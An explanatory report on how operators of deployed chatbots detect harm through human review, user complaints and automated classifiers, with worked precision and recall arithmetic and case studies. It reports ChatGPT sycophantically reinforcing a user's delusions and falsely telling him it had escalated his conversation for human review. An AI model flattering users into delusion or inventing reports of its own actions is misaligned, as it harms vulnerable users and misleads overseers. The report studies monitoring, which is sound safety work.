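# Human review, user complaints and automated metrics as ways to detect harm from deployed generative AI

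## The three channels and the questions that decide what each can see

A generative AI system produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the most familiar kind. A system is deployed once a company lets the public or paying customers use it, and the company that runs it is its operator.

Testing before release tells operators less about how a generative AI system will behave than it would for ordinary software, because the same request can produce a different answer each time and real users bring requests and circumstances that no tester thought of. So operators keep monitoring the system after release. Speed and outages are fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to find out that the system may have hurt somebody.

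Operators of a running AI system learn that it may have caused harm through three main monitoring channels: people read conversations, users complain, and software measures the traffic. No channel catches everything, but what each one misses is fairly predictable from a few facts about the harm.

### What an operator runs and what it can record

A deployed system has a model at its centre, a program that has learned from a very large amount of data to produce text or images. The operator builds a product around the model by adding an app or website, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, and storage for the conversations. Some operators trained the model themselves, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Others pay to use another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's.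 The model's developer then handles the requests without knowing what happens after it returns the answers, and the operator, which knows its customers, has little insight into the model.

Consumer chatbots generate detailed records of their use. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026, for example, the company collects prompts and uploaded files, the IP address and time of each request, the user's device type, general location and date of birth, and whether they gave feedback on an answer. These records omit nearly everything that happens after the user closes the window, such as whether they took the chatbot's advice or sent anyone a picture it generated.

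Conversation records also expire. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. If automated safety systems flagged the conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and the scores the software gave it for up to seven years. It keeps data that comes with user feedback for five years. So if a complaint arrives six months late, about a deleted conversation that no software flagged, the operator may have nothing to check it against. Google said in a March 2025 help page that once human reviewers have read a Gemini conversation, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes their activity.

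Business customers often get stricter limits on data retention. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, and its staff cannot read them. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception because the law requires OpenAI to report them. Software can still check each request as it is processed, but nobody can read it later or compare it with earlier requests.

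Both OpenAI and Anthropic came to see this as too little. Anthropic began to require 30 days of log storage with its model Claude Fable 5, because the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this requirement difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a compromise in which customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic there and sends its flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI had previewed a similar design a month earlier, in which OpenAI employees see only the category and severity of an alert. In both designs, the customer's staff read the conversations instead of the operator's staff.

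Open models are the extreme case, because anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents. In those that involved fake nude images of real people, every identified tool was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. When someone runs such a tool at home, no operator keeps a log, and none of the three channels exists.

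### How the channels work

In human review, the operator's employees or contractors read conversations or outputs and judge them. A user complaint is a user's statement that something went wrong, made in the product, to support staff, to a regulator or in public. A user rating, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, is less informative because it gives no reason. An automated metric is any number that software computes from the traffic without a person reading it. Many such numbers come from a classifier, a model that scores text or images against a defined category such as self-harm. Others come from a model judge, a language model that follows written instructions to assess a conversation. A flag is a mark that software puts on an item that may be harmful or against the rules.

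OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes all three channels. The company runs automated detection, accepts reports from users and outsiders, and has staff who may review flagged content. Its detection tools include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal material.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company combines automated detection and human review to identify risks of violence. Software scans content and behaviour and flags accounts or conversations. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because the software may detect a signal but miss what the person meant. The reviewer can find a violation or a risk of violence, escalate the case, or dismiss it. A small number of cases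 receive a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when staff judge the danger to others imminent and credible.

Software checks conversations first because there are too many for people to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) states that the company's classifiers must be able to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Reviewers mostly read conversations that software has flagged or users have complained about, so human review depends on the other two channels. If the software misses a harmful conversation and the user doesn't report it, no reviewer will see it unless the operator also has people read randomly chosen conversations.

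Anthropic also learns of misuse through smaller routes, such as intelligence partners and open sources, and its investigators follow hacker forums.

### Harm, rule-breaking and the basic measures

Li and colleagues define harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", wording they take from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic sorts possible harms into physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy harms. A policy violation, by contrast, is content or conduct that breaks the operator's written rules.

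Harm can occur without a violation. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot for precedents and put one it invented before a judge. The request is innocent, but the answer may harm a litigant. Such inventions are called hallucinations. All but one of the cases in which Li and colleagues found that hallucination had damaged someone's civil liberties involved false AI text in court.

A violation can also occur without harm. Anthropic reports that its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons flagged some of the company's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts as part of their job and did not know the classifier was already running. The text was of a kind the rules forbid, but nobody was in danger. The classifier also mistakenly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A later step, in which software summarised several flagged conversations together, corrected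 these errors.

The distinction matters for counting because operators write most of their classifiers to match categories in their rules. A falling count of violations suggests better compliance with those rules, but it is weak evidence about harms outside them, such as invented precedents.

Four measures describe how well any channel does. Suppose that 1,000 conversations take place, that 20 of them harm somebody, and that a classifier marks 50. (The numbers are invented.)

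| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 35 | 945 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of the harmful conversations that the channel finds: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of the marked conversations that really are harmful: 15 of 50, or 30%.
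- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the channel marks by mistake: 35 of 980, or about 3.6%.

People often confuse the last two. A false alarm rate of 3.6% sounds excellent, yet a reviewer who works through the marked pile finds that seven in ten conversations are harmless. The reason is that harmless conversations are so much more numerous, and the effect gets worse as harm gets rarer. In general,

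precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)).

If prevalence falls from 2% to 0.2%, the same classifier's precision drops from 30% to about 4%. The classifier is as good as before, but the reviewer now reads about 24 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Precision takes less work to measure than recall. An operator can measure precision by having people read the 50 marked conversations and count the harmful ones. Measuring recall requires finding the five harmful conversations among the 950 unmarked ones, and a reader who draws 100 of the unmarked conversations at random will more often than not find none.

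The same arithmetic applies to complaints, since a complaint also marks a conversation. Social platforms often publish a proactive rate, which is the share of the items they acted on that they found before anyone reported them. This rate can rise while recall falls. Suppose a user complains about one of the five harmful conversations that the classifier missed, and the operator acts on all 16 it now knows of. Its proactive rate is 15 of 16, or 94%, and the two channels together have a recall of 80%. Without that complaint, the proactive rate would have been 100% and recall would have been 75%.

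All these figures depend on the unit counted. The same traffic can have very different rates per message, per conversation and per account. On a social platform, the natural unit may be the view, because a harmful post that nobody sees does little harm.

### Why a private chatbot differs from a social platform

Most of these tools come from social media companies, where people have argued for more than a decade over what content to remove. The tools carry over well enough to generative AI, but the situation in which operators use them differs in at least three respects.

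Anyone who sees a post can report it, but a chatbot conversation normally has only one human participant. In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI invites people to report a problematic ChatGPT conversation that someone has shared with them, which is about the only way a stranger could come across one. Even parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's conversations, though OpenAI may notify them in rare cases when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Some AI products now have public features, such as OpenAI's feed of user posts with likes, but most of what a chatbot does is private conversation, where there are almost no bystanders to report harm.

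That leaves the user as the main witness. On a social platform, the person who reports a post is usually not its author. A chatbot user, however, may be the victim, as when a false answer costs them money, or the wrongdoer, as when they want help with a fraud and so are unlikely to report it. They can also be both. Someone who asks for a way to hurt themselves is seeking help that the operator does not want its model to give, and is also in danger. A rule written for abusive posters would ban the account, which may be the worst thing to do to a person in crisis. A study of moderation in generative AI products, summarised by the University of Chicago, recommends giving users a more direct part in reporting and appeals. This makes sense where no one else can report, but it doesn't help when the user is the wrongdoer.

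Another question is who wrote the content. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, people compose most of what appears on Twitter or Instagram, whereas an AI system composes its output algorithmically, even if a human prompted it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social platforms' written rules, found that many platforms treat AI-made posts as user content and so hold whoever made and shared the post responsible. That approach is workable for a platform that only hosts the post, but it fits badly when a company's own chatbot wrote the offending sentence to a user who had asked for nothing improper.

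The enforcement actions that OpenAI lists on its transparency page include suspending accounts, warning users, blocking the sharing of content and removing forum posts. All of these act on users or what they have made, and none changes the model. But a model that has given one user a harmful answer may give it to another. Fixing that means retraining the model or changing its standing instructions, and Anthropic describes its safety staff working with its training staff on both. A chatbot operator therefore needs its monitoring channels to detect faults in its own product as well as bad behaviour by its customers. The operator also has a mixed motive, because complaints about the model's answers reflect on the company.

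### Five questions to ask of a harm

Before choosing a channel, an operator can put five questions to the harm it is worried about.

Does the harm show in a single conversation, or only across many? An influence operation might use a chatbot to write thousands of political comments under false names. Each request may read like ordinary copywriting, so a reviewer who sees only one of the conversations may correctly find nothing wrong with it. Anthropic looks for such campaigns with software that summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, to find behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate".

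Another question is whether the harmed person knows about the harm. A user who believes an invented fact has no reason to complain. In the incidents Li and colleagues studied, hallucination was the most frequent failure behind harm to people who dealt with the system directly. Users tend to complain about hallucinations late, after something else has exposed the mistake, and they don't complain if nothing exposes it.

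Another question is whether users mind what a chatbot is doing at the time, because they can understand it fully and still like it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at real conversations that a classifier had rated as having moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot distorts what a user believes, values or does. Among interactions that users rated, these received a higher share of thumbs-up than interactions in general. The finding concerns potential harm and covers only the minority of users who leave ratings, so it does not show that users enjoy being harmed. It does show that low ratings are a poor way for an operator to find these conversations. If the operator trained its next model on those ratings, the model could produce more conversations of this kind.

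One question is whether the harmed person is a user. Often they are not, and a complaint button inside the product is then of little use to them. When somebody makes a pornographic image of a classmate, the classmate may have no account, no conversation to report and no idea which product made the image. Li and colleagues found that most of their incidents hurt people who had not interacted with the system. An earlier review of 639 incidents, covering all types of AI, had found the opposite, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. But their sample comes from public incident databases, which favour sensational and easily understood cases such as deepfakes (convincing fakes of real people), so the true proportion could be quite different. Slow harms to users, such as growing dependence, rarely enter these databases because there is no single event to report.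 OpenAI has a web form and an email address through which people can ask it to correct false statements about them in ChatGPT's output, but they have to learn of a statement before they can use either.

The remaining question is whether the harm happens on the platform or later, elsewhere. Several companies have lost money to criminals who used deepfakes to impersonate their executives. The operator of a voice generator would have at most a script and an audio file, since the theft takes place on a telephone call. The victim knows about the theft and objects to it, but complains to the bank and the police. Sometimes the outcome stays unknown. One incident in the collection of Li and colleagues concerns a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The researchers assumed the worst case here, as they did whenever reports did not settle whether harm had occurred. A reviewer with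 the full conversation would know what the chatbot advised, but not whether the dog could have been saved.

### The state of practice in March 2026

How well does anyone do this? The most systematic survey comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the number AI 800-4. For it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, industry and universities, and on a review of 87 papers. They sorted what they heard and read into six categories of monitoring:

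- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service steady?
- human factors: is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?
- security: can it withstand attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the law and other rules?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

None of the six categories is specifically for harm, so harms are spread across them. A misleading answer to a lonely user belongs under human factors, a stolen business account under security, and a gradual loss of skills across a population under large-scale impacts. An operator could therefore have a decent programme in several categories and still not know whom it had harmed.

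Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and even common terminology as "nascent". One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others pointed to a shortage of reliable labelled data, meaning examples for which someone has established the right answer. Without such data, an operator cannot fill in the rows of the table above, and any figure it gives for recall is a guess. Participants also named the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Counting flags because they are readily available fits that description.

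The survey collects views and did not test any method. The workshops were not recorded, so its quotations come from notes, and its literature review ends with papers from June 2025, so it does not cover the customer-held storage schemes of 2026. It is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but weak evidence of how common each difficulty is. Human factors made up a larger share of the remarks at the workshops than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

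Two of the survey's open questions concern the balance between the channels, and NIST's short summary, *New Report*, lists both among its highlights. The first is how to reduce the monitoring burden on end users. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them, and some of the literature adds that people do not report when reporting is laborious or when they do not know that they can. The second is how to combine automated monitoring with human-validated monitoring. This is harder if an operator relies on software to reduce the burden on users, because people must check the software, and the survey also records that reviewers struggle to keep up with the speed and complexity of live traffic.

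## Automated checks on single conversations

The simplest job an operator can give monitoring software is to decide whether a single message or conversation fits a written definition of a category. Classifiers and model judges both do this, but people tell them what to look for in different ways, which affects what they cost and how they go wrong.

### From a written category to a flag

Defining the category to detect is difficult. If the instruction is to find "emotional manipulation", two careful readers will disagree about many examples, and software trained on their answers will reproduce the disagreement. For *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors at Microsoft for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, and they fixed the definitions first. Under their definition of "claiming emotions", an unqualified "I miss you" counts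 but "I'm happy to help" doesn't. They also chose only behaviours that a reader can recognise from a single response. Narrow definitions like these produce consistent labels, but they exclude closely related behaviours, and a behaviour that is hard to define may never get a detector.

The operator then needs labelled examples. When the harm is rare, a random sample of conversations contains very few. The team can search where it already expects harm, but then it mostly finds harms it already knows about. It can also generate examples. Akpinar and colleagues had a language model write prompts meant to provoke each of eight behaviours, sent them to several current chatbot models, and collected 47,062 responses. They labelled every response for all eight. Even with these prompts, only 2.7% of the labels were positive.

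Labels also contain mistakes, and a detector trained on them learns those mistakes. A language model did most of the labelling here, judging each item three times and taking the majority verdict. The three verdicts were not unanimous in about 13% of cases. One human annotator checked a selected sample and agreed with 92.4% of the labels overall, but with only 83.1% for the one of the eight behaviours where agreement was lowest.

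With examples in hand, the operator can train a classifier. A common recipe begins by converting each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. Training then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful examples and low for the others. For the simplest classifier that Akpinar and colleagues tested, the list has 3,072 numbers and the score is

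score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b)),

where the x's describe the text, and the w's and b come from training. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Scoring another message costs next to nothing, which matters with millions of messages a day. But if the operator changes its definition, somebody has to relabel the examples and train again.

A model judge needs no training examples, though the operator still needs labelled examples to test how well it works. The operator writes the definition and its exceptions in ordinary language and can change the rule by editing the text. However, each verdict requires a run of a large model, and the same judge may give different verdicts on the same text, or none at all. The OpenAI model that Akpinar and colleagues used did not reliably return judgments about encouraging privacy violations, so they used a DeepSeek model for that category.

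Someone must set the classifier score above which the software flags a conversation. A lower threshold finds more harm but produces more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If a person then reads it, a false alarm takes a few minutes of their time and intrudes on the user's privacy, whereas if the software blocks the account, an innocent user loses access. An operator could reasonably set a low threshold for review and a higher one, on the same score, for blocking.

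A classifier's score of 0.8 can safely be read as an 80% chance of harm only after calibration, in which developers adjust the scores to match how often the classifier is right. Calibration holds for traffic similar to the data used to calibrate, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against assuming that it still holds in a live product.

Checks also differ in when they run and whose words they score. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. A real-time check can stop an answer before the user sees it, but it has to be fast and cannot use anything that comes later in the conversation. An overnight check can use a slower model and the whole exchange, but the harm may have happened by then. The Microsoft detectors score only the chatbot's side, which limits the handling of sensitive user text and focuses on the part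 that the developer can change. However, a user who writes about suicide and gets a bland reply would not trigger them.

Finally, the system has to handle the flag. OpenAI sends flags about violence to trained reviewers, and when it detects signs of acute distress, it switches that part of the conversation to a better-suited model. Other flags may only be counted.

### Matching known images

Hash-matching skips most of this procedure because the software only checks an image's fingerprint against a list of known ones. An exact fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so services often use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the image.

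Fingerprint matching works unusually well for child sexual abuse material. The same images circulate for years, so a list of fingerprints compiled from old cases continues to match new copies. The images are illegal whatever the uploader's purpose, so the software does not have to interpret a conversation. People have already examined the listed images, and companies can share the fingerprints without sharing the images. False alarms are rare because an innocent photograph seldom has nearly the same fingerprint as a listed one.

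But hash-matching cannot detect a picture that nobody has listed, which is a serious gap for generative AI because image generators are built to make new pictures. OpenAI therefore uses hash-matching for known material and a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, for images that may be new. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers makes the same division. It also points them to a list of AI-generated abuse images from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. That list helps detect copies of a generated image after somebody has found the first. A further detection tool came out in November 2026 with OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

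Text has no good equivalent. A blocklist can catch a particular phrase or web address, but people rarely word requests for help with fraud the same way.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 of them, or 100 a day, harms somebody. Suppose the operator has a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, which would be respectable in a laboratory test.

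The classifier finds 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also marks 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 conversations in the pile, 90 are harmful, so precision is about 0.9%. A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal:

| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

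Better recall hardly improves precision. A classifier that found all 100 harmful conversations and kept the 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 1.0%. So when a developer advertises a detector for a rare harm by how much of the harm it catches, it is more useful to ask for the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, to at least two decimal places.

If a reviewer needs three minutes per conversation (an invented figure), the flagged conversations in the top row would take about 500 hours to read, which is a day's work for about 63 people working eight hours each. Seven people could read those in the second row. Few operators would pay 63 people to find 90 conversations a day. They would probably raise the threshold until their staff could review every flagged conversation, which would lower recall.

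A cheaper remedy is a cascade, in which a classifier screens every conversation and a model judge examines only those the classifier flags. If the judge confirms 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, it passes on 81 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%, and the expensive model runs on only 1% of the traffic. Recall drops to 81%, because the judge misses some harmful conversations and never sees those the classifier missed. The gain in precision is somewhat optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach the judge are the ones that are hard to classify.

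The rarity of real harms depends heavily on the type of harm and the unit being counted. The Decoder reported OpenAI's estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show indicators of suicide or self-harm. With 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate per user would have a precision of about 6% for the first group and 12% for the second.

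These estimates deserve some suspicion. OpenAI called them rough, and Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company had not described its method in detail and had warned that later figures might not be comparable. And if software did the counting, a false alarm rate of 0.1% could account for two thirds of a 0.15% result, unless the analysts corrected for it.

Abuse images are far rarer. Thorn (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 its products processed about 1.1 trillion files and found about 1.4 million suspected abuse files, or one in 784,000. That count may include false alarms, and it leaves out any abuse files the tools missed. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged more than a billion innocent files. If the 1.4 million includes every flag, the actual rate was at most 1.3 in a million, even if every flag was wrong. Few conversation classifiers could come close to that,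 because what counts as harm in a conversation is much less clear.

### The Brooks transcript

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT had encouraged these beliefs in a conversation that lasted some 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. He stopped believing them after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

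Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes applying OpenAI's own safety classifiers to ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had developed these classifiers in research with MIT and released them publicly. They are designed to detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and other qualities that can reinforce a delusion. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness".

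The result is strong evidence that the problem was detectable. Tools that OpenAI had helped build flagged the transcript from the chatbot's words alone, without a diagnosis of the man reading them. They flagged nearly every message, which is a much better signal than one odd sentence in an otherwise normal exchange.

The result is more limited as evidence about live monitoring. Adler picked the transcript because he knew the conversation had gone badly, so it can be used to assess recall in one case but not false alarms. Chatbots often agree with people, so the same classifiers might also flag many messages in ordinary, harmless conversations. If they flagged 40%, an alarm based on single messages would be useless, although one based on an extreme share of flagged messages over a long period might still work. An operator would need scores from a large random sample of traffic to choose between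 these designs.

Adler ran the classifiers after the conversations took place, so his analysis does not show that OpenAI received warnings about Brooks and ignored them. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said it was using the classifiers on live conversations. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation and that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That is a fair description if the tools were part of a research project. It would be a much more serious charge if they had been running on Brooks's account, which nothing in the transcript establishes. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the model's responses to people in distress.

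The transcript also shows ChatGPT falsely claiming that the conversation had been flagged for review. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it said it would escalate the matter for review. When he doubted this, it added that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the status some hours later, it wrote that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

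ChatGPT had made all of this up. Its answers were insistent enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wrote to ask the company whether the feature now existed. OpenAI confirmed that the model could not start a human review or see whether automatic flags existed. The classifiers that check a conversation are separate programs, and the chatbot produces plausible text about them as it does about anything else.

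A false confirmation like this can also prevent real complaints, because a user who believes that a report has gone in has little reason to file one. Brooks persisted and wrote to the support staff, but someone less sceptical might have stopped there, and OpenAI would never have received the complaint. Adler mentions another ChatGPT user in crisis who believed that the chatbot was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler proposes giving the model an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A button that actually sends a report would also help.

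### Detecting risk factors instead of harm

Akpinar and colleagues begin from the difficulty that Brooks's case illustrates. Whether flattery or affection from a chatbot hurts someone depends on the person and builds up over time, and the operator's records contain neither the person's state of mind nor what became of them. So the Microsoft team gave up on detecting psychological harm in a message and detected eight things a chatbot may do that could plausibly lead to it:

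- claiming consciousness, such as wanting to go on existing
- claiming human experience, such as a childhood or a sister
- claiming physical embodiment, such as sitting next to the user
- claiming emotions beyond ordinary politeness
- attachment reinforcement, such as asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely
- human-replacement encouragement, in which the chatbot presents itself as better than friends, family or professionals
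- an unconditional-agreement promise, such as undertaking never to question the user's decisions
- privacy-violation encouragement, such as helping the user to track another person secretly

They compared four detectors. The first was the linear model, the weighted sum described above. The second was a small neural network that used the same embeddings and could learn more complicated patterns. The third was a model judge given the written definitions, and the fourth was a cascade in which the linear model screened responses and the judge confirmed them. The table gives averages over the eight behaviours on responses that the human annotator had labelled and the team had held back from training. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The team calculated it for each behaviour before averaging.

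| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Model judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, scored within a few points of a large language model and cost a tiny fraction as much to run. The more complex neural network did not clearly improve on the linear model. The cascade made 73% fewer calls to the judge than judging everything would have. All four methods were poor at recognising claims of emotion, with F1 between 0.53 and 0.58, perhaps because polite English often sounds like an expression of feeling.

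The test probably makes them all look more accurate than they are. The responses came from the same artificial process as the training data, and the annotator's sample had a higher share of positive cases than real traffic would, which raises precision, as the previous calculation showed. The classifiers also learned from labels produced by the judge's procedure. They therefore largely imitate the judge, and their agreement with it is not independent evidence that either is right.

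The gap between the detectors was much wider on real conversations. The team tried them on excerpts that Reddit users had posted from Replika, a companion chatbot, and checked a sample of the flags by hand. The linear model's precision was 38%, half its precision on the artificial data, while the cascade's was 76%. The sample had only 100 flags, so both numbers are approximate. On a small public set of responses from DelusionEval, a collection of conversations linked to delusions, the linear model reached 66% and the cascade 97%. Having a judge confirm the flags seems to matter most on unfamiliar traffic.

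The judge also had problems with Replika, where it marked 26.7% of the responses as claims to have a physical body. Many Replika users role-play, and the chatbot narrates actions between asterisks. Of the responses the judge marked, 77% contained such narration, against 25% of the rest. The classifiers marked fewer responses because the team had excluded role-play from their training data. Akpinar and colleagues leave open whether the judge or the classifiers were right. A narrated action such as holding somebody's hand might be obvious fiction to one user and part of a relationship to another, so more labelling would settle the question only if the annotators first agreed on what the category is for.

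They also ran tests on WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations with older OpenAI models. The behaviours were rare there, so the linear model sent only 2.9% of the checks to the judge. The flag rates from this test are hard to rely on, though, because the cascade marked 1.5% of responses and the judge alone marked only 0.4%. The cascade marks a response only when the judge agrees, so it should not mark more than the judge does, apart from some variation between runs. This problem doesn't affect the saving in judge calls, which depends only on the screening stage.

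None of the eight behaviours is in itself a harm. One chatbot in WildChat claimed to have once had a Roblox account, which was false but probably hurt nobody. A chatbot could also persuade a man to stop taking his medication without claiming a body, a feeling or a friendship. The study measured how accurately the detectors recognise the behaviours, but it did not test whether the behaviours predict harm. To test that, researchers would have to follow users over time and measure how they fare independently of the chat logs. Until someone does, a count of risk factors is useful for comparing two versions of a model but unsafe for drawing conclusions about a user. Akpinar and colleagues say explicitly that nobody should use the detections to judge individual people or conversations.

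There is some evidence that the detected behaviours cluster. In 705 conversations from DelusionEval, a response that showed one of the behaviours was often followed by another that showed the same one. This happened 3.6 times as often as the overall rate would predict for claims of emotion, and 7.3 times as often for attachment reinforcement. Different behaviours also tended to appear together in one response. But the collection consists of conversations that went wrong in similar ways, so the clustering alone doesn't show that it can distinguish harmed users from unharmed ones. Companion chatbots might produce the same clusters with contented users.

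### What these checks regularly miss

A classifier detects only the kinds of harm it was built to find, so making it more accurate does not help detect harms that nobody thought to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how widespread the problem was.

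One response is to ask model judges a broader question. OpenAI has used them to search millions of conversations for places where the model's behaviour affected the user badly, including cases that its written rules cover only loosely. Some of the problems showed only in a slight change in the user's tone, and some appeared imperceptible to users. An instruction to look for bad effects covers more problems than a list of forbidden topics, but it leaves more to the judge's discretion, which makes false alarms harder to predict. Another response is to drop the categories and let software group conversations by topic. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio and has compared the results with those of its safety classifiers.

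A system can have a category for a type of harm and still fail to alert anyone when it occurs. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that testers at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, posed as teenagers on linked accounts to test OpenAI's alerts to parents. Some conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour, and one tester wrote openly about planning suicide. No parent received an alert. An alert requires both software and trained reviewers to find cause for concern, so the tests can't show which step failed. The classifier may have missed the messages, the threshold may have been too high, or a reviewer may have seen the flag and decided against an alert. Each of these failures would need a different fix.

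#### Harm that builds over many turns

Few messages in a delusional conversation look alarming alone, so a classifier that scores one message at a time can miss the problem. A compliment about someone's mathematics is harmless the first time, but the classifier gives the hundredth compliment the same score.

The obvious remedy is to give the software the whole conversation, but this takes a lot of computation for a transcript as long as Brooks's, particularly if the software has to start again after every new message. Scoring each reply separately and adding up the results takes less computation, but the errors add up too. With a false alarm rate of 1% per reply and independent errors, a harmless conversation of 200 replies has an 87% chance of at least one false flag. The operator would have to ignore single flags and wait for many. Ten or more false flags would occur by chance in fewer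 than one such conversation in 10,000. In practice the errors are not independent, because whatever confuses a detector once, such as role-play, tends to recur throughout the conversation. Some harmless conversations would therefore be flagged even with a high threshold, and they would mostly come from the same kinds of users.

Researchers at Stanford have proposed flagging extended sequences of messages in which a chatbot expresses attachment or misrepresents itself as sentient. This would at least look for the right kind of pattern. Someone would still have to decide how long a sequence must be before it is flagged, and a longer minimum would leave the user in the conversation for longer before the check responds.

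The chatbot's own safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI has acknowledged. This problem is separate from failures of the monitoring software, but the two coincide because the model behaves worst in the conversations that are hardest to check. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to handle warning signs that are spread out. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT receives them later if they are relevant to a serious risk. This works across separate conversations, where a request may look innocent without knowing what the user said in an earlier one.

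In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses from ChatGPT improved by 50% in scenarios about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in scenarios about harming others. The tests used simulated conversations built to be difficult, so they do not measure what share of real dangerous conversations OpenAI detects. A model could also improve on such a test just by being more careful with everyone, but OpenAI checked for this and found ordinary answers broadly comparable in quality. The notes can also be wrong. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could make a later innocent request look suspicious.

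#### Languages and dialects

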